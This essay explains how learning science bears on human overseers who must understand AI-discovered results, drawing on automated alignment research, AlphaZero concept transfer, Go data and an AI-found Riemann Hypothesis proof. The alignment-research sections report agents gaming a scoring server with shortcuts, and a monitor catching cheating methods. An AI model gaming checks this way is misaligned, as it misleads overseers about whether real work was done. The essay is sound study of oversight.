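# What learning science offers for conveying AI-discovered knowledge to human overseers

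## What does an overseer have to learn from an AI's discovery?

An overseer is a person who must judge, approve, correct or direct the work of an AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give as examples a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient, a designer who watches a system's performance over many cases and decides when to retrain it, and a compliance officer with the power to order that retraining. They argue that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see when to act and have enough control to do so. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people must oversee every high-risk AI system.

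Oversight gets harder when an AI system finds a result, method or concept that no human knew before. Such AI-discovered knowledge comes without a textbook or a teacher, and the overseer may have to learn part of it before deciding what to do with it. Learning science, the study of how people acquire and keep knowledge, has decades of findings, but nearly all of them concern material that some teacher already understood.

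AI safety research already provides cases of the newer kind. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open research problem with very little direction. The title is Anthropic's name for these agents, and alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings with the others and a server that scored its ideas. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model represents people, and the strong model represents a future AI system that is smarter than they are.

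The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score with the weak teacher's labels − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered three quarters of the gap, a PGR of 0.75. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat comparisons and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents took five more days and reached 0.97, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

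The agents' methods were less effective on mathematics and code, which the agents had not worked on. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system, as they report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models, but the gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

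The researchers could still understand what the agents had found, and in far less time than they would have needed to invent it. They do not expect this to last. Anthropic warns of an "alien science", in which the models' ideas become much harder to verify, or contain corruptions that people struggle to catch. An overseer needs to learn a sound idea and reject a corrupted one, but the two may look the same from the outside.

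### Three ways of knowing a result

An overseer may know only that a result passed a check, understand why it holds, or be able to use it on a new case. A shortcut that one of Anthropic's agents took shows how much these differences matter.

The strong model had to learn from the weak teacher's labels to tell correct answers to math problems from wrong ones. The agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.

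An overseer who knows only that the server gave a method a high score can rank it against other methods, or reject a method that has no score, but would have accepted this one. Testing it on new questions from a different source would probably not have exposed it either, because Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data kept their high scores on such questions.

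An overseer who understands why the method works sees that the teacher plays no part in it. The high score is real, but it doesn't show how a weak supervisor could train a strong model, so the researchers were right to disqualify the entry.

To use the result, an overseer has to know where the trick would fail. It fails on problems where most attempts share the same mistake. It doesn't apply at all to questions such as which of two chat replies is better, because there are no repeated answers to count. An overseer who knows this can decide where to apply a method, what to test next, and how to redesign the test so that the trick no longer works. This kind of knowledge is hard to get. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

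Overseers need to understand how honest methods work too. The agents' second-best method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much worse on code than on mathematics. Anyone who understood this could have predicted before the run that the method would fail on code.

A person can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Engineers use formulas whose derivations they have forgotten. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that an AI proof of the hypothesis passed every check within a day. Yet *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

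### Is a passed check enough?

Researchers disagree about whether overseers need to know more than that a discovery passed its check. The case that they don't is strongest in mathematics, where software such as the proof assistant Lean can test every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) holds in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters in mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a verified proof does not depend on its author's reputation or diligence. If so, an overseer who also insists on following the proof adds a slow and fallible check to a fast and very reliable one.

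Outside mathematics, the check is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false). Before each run, another copy of Claude read the agent's code and blocked forbidden shortcuts. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen.

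The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. An AI monitor searched the records for cheating and caught it in 39 of 1,601 methods, none of which became a reported result. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in letting "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decide whether a fix works. The agents found working methods without an overseer who understood each one.

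Somebody still has to know what the benchmark measures, as an example from the August study shows. A method failed the study's capability check if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and all ten winning methods passed. Yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because the test was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. Chen and colleagues state that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. An overseer who had heard only that the models "passed the capability check" would believe that their abilities were unchanged, which the study had not established.

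This mistake is possible even with proof checking. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, some came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, sets out tests to run before trusting such code. In a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts around 38 theorems, out of 290 with code, for which the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Lean can verify such code even though the main theorem remains unproved.

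*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) turns this worry into a general argument. Researchers can't give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests. Someone must judge how much these measures reveal about the AI's behavior when serious harm is possible, and then combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each find that a new model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, even though each is correct within its stated uncertainty. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but here the error might be discovered only after people had deployed a dangerous system.

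Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that present methods allow other AI systems to make these judgements. Schemes in which AIs debate each other, or split a question into smaller ones, still leave some of the pieces to human judgement. Models that share training data and weights are also likely to share mistakes. But Bowkis and colleagues define the hardest tasks partly as ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they expect that selecting and training better judges will probably not be enough. Their argument shows that somebody or something must judge, but whether teaching can make people good enough at it is a separate, empirical question.

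In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating research by its output from evaluating it by the process that produced it. People often have good evidence about a human colleague's process, for instance that the colleague is honestly trying to do good research. They may have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they rely more on the output. Carlsmith is optimistic about evaluating output that experiments or formal methods can test, but much less so about evaluating conceptual work, which is tested mainly by people thinking about it.

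Mathematicians have a further reason to want understanding. Tao argues that a verified proof contributes fully to its field only when other mathematicians have digested it and built it into their own work. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, count insight as part of what a proof is. Both claims concern the purpose of mathematics, and an overseer could reject them and still need to understand a result to make a decision. A passed check is enough when the overseer knows exactly what it tested and the decision depends on nothing else. It can be enough for choosing between two methods on the same benchmark, but not for approving one of them for a new and more powerful model, because that approval depends on a case the benchmark did not contain.

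### What learning involves

To follow or use a result, a person has to learn something, which involves both working memory and long-term memory. Working memory is where a person holds and combines information while thinking. It can hold only a few new items at a time, and they fade within seconds unless the person keeps attending to them. Long-term memory holds what a person has learned, sometimes for life. A schema is an organised piece of long-term knowledge that working memory handles as a single unit.

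One of the agents' methods from April, Overlap Density, shows how a schema helps a reader. It keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data. One of its ingredients is a "cross-fitted logistic probe". A machine-learning researcher can treat the phrase as one familiar idea, but a newcomer has to keep several parts in mind at once: a simple classifier, a division of the data into portions, training on all portions but one, and predictions for the portion left out. Wen and colleagues call the method alien, but they could still make sense of it, perhaps because its ingredients are mostly standard tools in their field. A discovery built from ingredients that nobody has a schema for would probably be harder to understand.

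Experts have more schemas for a subject than novices do. A person is an expert or a novice only in relation to particular material, so a leading researcher can be close to a novice on a concept that an AI system found last week. Transfer means applying a lesson to a case it didn't cover. An overseer who studied the method on chat data and used that to predict the failure on code would have shown transfer.

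Researchers compare ways of teaching by their effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose two groups of engineers study the same method, one with an explanation and one without, and then take the same test. The groups average 75 and 70 points, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, so the effect size is (75 − 70) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Papers report this as d = 0.5, or use the letter g for a version that corrects for small samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

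The effect size depends on how much the test-takers' scores vary. Among specialists whose scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same five-point gain gives d = 1.0. An effect size from a mixed class of pupils is therefore a poor predictor of the effect size for a team of experts, even if both groups gain the same number of points from the teaching.

Participants in learning research are usually pupils and undergraduates. They are easy to find in large numbers, students often take part for course credit, and most begin as novices in the subject being taught. Overseers are scarce and expensive. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours' work, or as much as $1,200 each. Experiments with people at the top of a field are rare and small. In one, chess grandmasters studied ideas from a program stronger than any human player.

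## Have experts ever learned from a system better than any human?

DeepMind built AlphaZero to learn chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Grandmasters already had strong chess programs, but they mostly used them to check particular moves and positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas inside the program that do not appear in human play, and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world. All four improved, though the experiment was too small to settle much. Evidence from thousands of professional Go players is broader but harder to interpret.

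### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses a move in two steps. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and picks the best one. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations.

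Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a neural network's activations. Researchers have used this assumption to find many human concepts in neural networks, but a search based on it would miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

To find a direction, Schut and colleagues compare the line of play that the search chose with a worse line that it explored and rejected. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of the rejected line. The task is to find a non-zero vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

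v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

The inequality means the concept is at least as strongly present all along the good line as along the bad one. For plans that work by keeping something out of the position, the inequality is reversed. Keeping most of the vector's entries at zero removes whatever is irrelevant to the concept. Schut and colleagues also add inequalities for rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

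They looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on Elo, the standard measure of playing strength in chess. Because both versions were strong, a disagreement suggests that AlphaZero learned something about the position late in its training.

This procedure produces many vectors, and plenty of them represent ideas players already know or patterns that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the concepts by whether they can be taught and whether they are new.

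For the teaching filter, the student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero that could play chess but hadn't learned the concept. Schut and colleagues used the latest copy that chose the same best move as the finished program in less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the finished program's moves on some of these positions, then tested it on others. The student learned much more this way than when it was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played the concept's positions as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

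The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector from k directions of each kind:

novelty = error using k human directions − error using k AlphaZero directions

A concept passed if the result was positive for every k tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first filter, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 candidates.

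Both filters are proxies for whether a concept is new to people and whether people can learn it. A positive novelty score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do, but a grandmaster may still have had the same idea. The teaching filter tests whether one neural network can learn the concept from another of the same design, and people may find different things easy. Many of the 97.6% of vectors that were rejected were probably familiar ideas or flukes, so the figure doesn't mean that people could learn only 2.4% of what AlphaZero knows. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that a neural network had already learned, so their results are little evidence about the rest.

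### Four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) names its four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In the first phase, the grandmasters chose a move in each puzzle without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Chess coaches often teach similarly, using sets of puzzles on one theme. With this method, the researchers didn't have to put AlphaZero's concepts into words.

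| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The percentages make the individual gains look more solid than they are, because the third player solved only two more puzzles and the fourth only one more.

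Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.12 for this average, but their own counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. With the larger error, the gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but it is much less certain than the published figure implies. They call the study a proof of concept.

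A larger difficulty is that the study had no control group. Some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the players learned particular concepts or just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who always look for non-obvious moves. There were also so few puzzles that a random split could easily have put the easier ones in the final phase. The experiment with the student network, unlike the one with humans, included a comparison with random positions.

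A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Since the program is much stronger than any person, agreeing with it is a reasonable sign of a good move. But this rule gives no credit for a different move that is nearly as good, and a match doesn't show why the player chose the move. The players' written comments give a little insight into their reasoning. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the final phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then played something else. They could see the idea but did not rely on it, and an overseer who did the same would still make the same decision as before.

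A grandmaster seems to have learned a concept that combines improving the placement of one's own pieces with creating small weaknesses in the opponent's position. In a puzzle from the lesson, the player made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move left Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still stands better, though White would be lost if Black's pawn were not on h6.

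This player solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two after it. One solution was a bishop move that forces a rook into a passive position before White opens play on the other side of the board. The other was a bishop move that stops the opponent from advancing a pawn. Neither repeats the h-pawn trick, so the player may have learned something more general from the examples. But two correct answers on only four puzzles are weak evidence of transfer.

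Another concept involves gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. The missed move advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The player considered and rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In AlphaZero's calculation, the rook is badly placed there and White keeps pushing the pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that players weigh material, king safety and space differently from AlphaZero, and such habits can make an expert reject an unfamiliar move after seeing it. They also suggest that this concept may need more examples.

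### Did Go players get better?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with moves that broke long-standing traditions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the most famous of these, move 37 of the second game. After a comparable program became publicly available in 2017, human moves matched such a program's choices far more often.

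Players can copy a program's moves without playing better. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tried to measure whether professionals had improved. Their data covered Scientific American's reported total of 5.8 million moves. tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, explains the two measures they used. The first scores each move against a Go program's favourite:

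decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97. The second measure, novelty, is 60 minus the number of the first move that produces a position not already in the database. A game that first reaches a new position at move 20 scores 40.

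Both measures rose after superhuman programs arrived, and more novel moves tended to be better. According to the essayist Karlsson, Shin and colleagues calculated that about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program, and the other 60% came from moves that departed from the program's choices.

The review *Computers and chess masters* describes two other findings that suggest the programs caused the improvement. Choi and colleagues (*Strategic Management Journal*, 2025) found that decision quality stayed roughly level until a free program of the new type came out in early 2017. It then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained more. The rise began when players could use a program at home, almost a year after they had watched AlphaGo win. In an earlier study by Shin and colleagues, Go players serving in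 the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. These soldiers are the closest thing to a control group in the Go evidence, although they may also have had less time for practice of any kind.

The competitive Go player behind tuesdaybornwhale accepts the data but thinks they show very little improvement in strength. The 2023 study covers only the first 60 moves of games that usually last around 240, because earlier work by a related group had found no improvement after that point. Much of the opening consists of *joseki*, standard sequences for a corner or side that players memorise. On this view, professionals learned the sequences the program plays most often but play the decisive part of the game no better than before.

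Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation by looking at moves played after a game reached a new position, and still found the improvement. tuesdaybornwhale replies that this test suits chess better than Go. Early in a game of Go, the corners hardly affect one another, so a new whole-board position can consist entirely of familiar corners. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, the position was new by move 7, but both players played only memorised moves before move 36.

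The objection also applies to the measure itself. In an even game, small changes greatly affect the chance of winning. On an empty board, the writer's program gives White a 44% chance with 6.5 compensation points for moving second, and 60% with 7.5. A mistake worth one point of territory therefore lowers the decision-quality score much more early in an even game than once one side is clearly ahead. This makes it risky to compare different stages of a game, though comparing the same stage across years is still reasonable.

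The objection is strong against the claim that Go players became more creative, but weaker against the claim that they learned something useful, because memorised sequences can win games. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, played a three-game match against KataGo, a free program that is stronger than any human. He started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points, lost the first game and won the other two. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, explains that KataGo steered the second game into a very complicated corner fight, and Shin Jinseo got through it by playing answers memorised from KataGo.

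Shin Jinseo won the last game by 11.5 points, a margin Morse calls "absolutely absurd" at this handicap. Another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who start with the same two stones. But the match conditions helped Shin. Some of KataGo's settings for handicap games were off. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), gives Shin's thinking time in the final game as five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

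On equal terms, the best human players are still far weaker than the best programs. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, puts the best human Elo ratings below 3,900 and AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Morse thinks Shin Jinseo calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo did in this match, and that the program's advantage lies in judging which of the resulting positions is best. If that is right, players have learned many of the program's moves but not the judgement that produces them.

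### More complex games, fewer patterns

Learning from a program may also make players more alike. A second study by Choi and colleagues, *The dual edges of AI* (2025), found that play had converged on fewer patterns, according to the summary in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026). This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because Shin and colleagues compared each game with the games before it, and novelty by that measure can rise even if players all adopt the same new patterns. Overseers who learn from a single AI system might likewise come to share its mistakes, which would make them less useful as checks on one another.

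Cerioli and colleagues looked beyond the opening and measured what they call strategic tension, the degree to which the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. When tension is high, a player can't settle one fight without affecting others. To measure it, the researchers first have KataGo estimate who will end up owning each point. They then place a stone at random, see which groups of stones and contested areas change together, and repeat this several times. From these changes they build a network, with stronger links between parts that affect each other more. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix, a number that grows when many parts are strongly linked.

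In professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, tension over the first 200 moves was fairly stable until it began to climb around 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019, then settled above its earlier level. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early part of the rise with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, which could not yet beat top professionals on equal terms. The rise therefore began before any system was better than the best humans, and AlphaGo can account for only part of it.

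General improvement is also an unlikely explanation, because stronger amateurs play with less tension than beginners. Professionals did not simply copy the surface of the programs' style either. Programs in computer tournaments tend to play near the edge and far from the previous move, while professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction since 2016. Because the change extends well past move 60, the study gives some support to the idea that players absorbed more than opening sequences.

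But higher tension does not mean stronger play. Cerioli and colleagues also counted errors, meaning moves that lost at least three points by KataGo's estimate while either side could still win. Professionals since 2016 made almost none in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle of the game and approached 15% near move 180, while the tournament programs' rate stayed low throughout. Fatigue and time pressure may explain part of the rise. Players now enter more complicated positions than their predecessors, but they still handle them much less reliably than the programs do.

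### When a machine's discovery lasts

A discovery may be useful to the first people who learn it and still be lost later. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes three conditions for a strategy found by a machine to last among people. The strategy must be hard enough to find that people would rarely discover it themselves, people must be able to learn it and pass it on, and its advantage must be visible so that learners can tell whom to copy.

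They tested the idea with 1,155 people and a task that met all three conditions. Participants made ten moves through a network of linked nodes, where each link changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because the losing links led to the ones worth 400. People tend to avoid immediate losses, so few were likely to discover this. A simple learning program could find the strategy by practising on 1,000 networks in five minutes, about the time a person needed to complete six.

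Brinkmann and colleagues divided the participants into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The other 15 had only humans. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves and repeated them, then tried the same network on their own. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Every network was different, so memorising a route did not help.

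Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found the best strategy and four others learned it from that player. In the populations with machines, 90% of the players in the second generation chose to learn from a machine. Machines played only in the first generation, but the strategy survived through every later generation in 9 of these 15 populations and died out in the other six.

Some of the benefit still faded. Players in the second generation, who could learn directly from a machine, scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in the human-only populations. By the last generation, the advantage had fallen to about 229 points. The estimates are uncertain, but a decline is what one would expect if players lose some of what the machine taught each time they pass it on.

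Brinkmann and colleagues also asked players to write down their approach. In each later generation of the populations with machines, between 30% and 50% mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody did in the human-only populations, except in the one that had found the strategy. The players knew that nobody in the next generation would read these notes, so they could only have passed the strategy on through their moves. Some of those who didn't mention it had never learned it, and others may have used it without putting it into words. A team of overseers could likewise have a method that works for them but be unable to explain it to whoever approves it.

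Brinkmann and colleagues varied the conditions in a computer simulation. Machines made a lasting difference when a strategy was hard for people to discover and moderately hard to pass on. The effect disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, as a real case that fails the learning condition. Scientists use its predictions, but as of 2025 it had not given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

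The third condition is the biggest problem for oversight. Participants in the network task could trust the score because only points mattered. In Anthropic's experiment, the agent that ignored the weak teacher also scored well, but people who copied it would have spread a trick that did nothing to solve the actual problem. The strategy in the network task was also simple enough to state in one sentence, and participants needed no specialist knowledge. The network experiment shows that a machine's discovery can survive in a group of people, but not that a complicated discovery would.

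### What games have that most overseen work lacks

The rules of chess and Go are fixed, so an idea that AlphaZero learned in training is just as valid in a grandmaster's game, and both players agree on who won. Games also end within hours, so a player who has misunderstood an idea soon has a chance to find out.

Players can also ask a program about any position, including ones they invent to test their own understanding. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study saw only fixed lines of play, and Schut and colleagues suggest that future studies let players try their own moves and see how the program replies. The form of the answer matters too. Earlier Go programs gave only a chance of winning, while KataGo also estimates the lead in points, which is how people judge a game. Morse, in the interview with Lantz, says this made KataGo more useful for learning than any program before it.

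These answers are not always right. KataGo sometimes misjudges complicated fights over whether a group of stones will survive, and players look for such positions so that its developers can train it on them. Even a wrong answer is about a specific position, which players can explore further.

An overseer rarely has the fixed rules and quick checks that games provide. To learn whether a method found by Anthropic's agents would also work on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers had to test it on that model, and some questions about future systems are too dangerous to settle by experiment. Mathematics is closer to games because its rules are fixed and a proof assistant can check a proof quickly. But a mathematician who wants to know which step contains the main idea still has to read the proof.

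## What happens when an AI's result is correct but nobody can read it?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was correct but far too long for anyone to read. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane, which puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, for a wider family of functions.

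### A proof without a paper

Alpöge published only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file contained comments. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called this figure a "joke" and that the real length is 60,000 pages.

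A specialist who reads five pages an hour, eight hours a day, 250 days a year would need six years to read 60,000 pages. Five pages an hour is fast for research mathematics. At one page an hour, the same reading would take 30 years.

Computers needed much less time. Jay puts the compile time at 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Once the code was compiled, one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, in tests Sutherland ran with Claude's help (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

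The Lean and Mathlib communities also looked for ways a passed check could mislead. They put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. In case Lean itself had a bug, they ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound.

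*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a human proof of the same hypothesis that appeared on the same day. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. A readable proof can easily be wrong, and De Toffoli and Duede, who think a proof must be something people can share and understand, concede that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

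### How far readers got

Readers worked out the outline of Alpöge's proof almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and describes three main steps. The first sets an upper limit on a certain combination of sums over the primes, written here as G(x):

G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2).

Here ε can be any small positive number, and there are arbitrarily large suitable values of Y. The second step rules out zeros to the right of Riemann's line, because such a zero would contradict this limit. The third step uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left, since each would have a mirror image on the right.

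The last two steps use familiar methods. The first is difficult because it applies about √x theta lifts in a row. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. For x equal to a million, the proof would chain about a thousand lifts.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a longer guide, written with three AI systems as an aid to studying the proof, and it had reached 265 pages two days after the release. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that limit to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. Both efforts seem to explain the outer part of the argument and leave the same core to the Lean code. Alpöge himself is not an expert in some of the mathematics that Claude used in that core.

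Within two days, anyone could know the theorem was true, and a number theorist could see why it follows from the hard estimate. But hardly anyone could explain why the estimate holds or judge where else the technique might work.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Other readers tried to make the proof smaller. Jay describes a community project, rh-trim, which found that the final argument is only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools this argument needs, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Removing everything the final theorem didn't use shrank the code by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

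Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November Luke Sernau, other colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a new version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that it proves the same theorems. Most of the original's length therefore had little to do with the problem's difficulty. Alpöge had told readers that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

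Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. At one page an hour, that is about eight months of reading instead of 30 years. Jay scaled this estimate down from 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge had made up as a joke. The same calculation from 60,000 pages gives about 310 pages, which is probably too low, since Rubinstein's guide is 265 pages long and still leaves 13 statements unproved.

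Sernau's team also posted an edition for human readers, with documentation and a guide to the files. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. Past some point, shortening a proof makes it harder to follow.

### A result that people absorbed in days

Another AI discovery from the same autumn spread much faster. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed number c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

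On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. Leaving aside a much smaller factor, its running time is

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)).

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the big-O constant, it is 0.75 when n = 2⁶⁴ and still about 0.31 when n = 2¹⁰²⁴. Anthropic published its own refutation shortly after OpenAI's.

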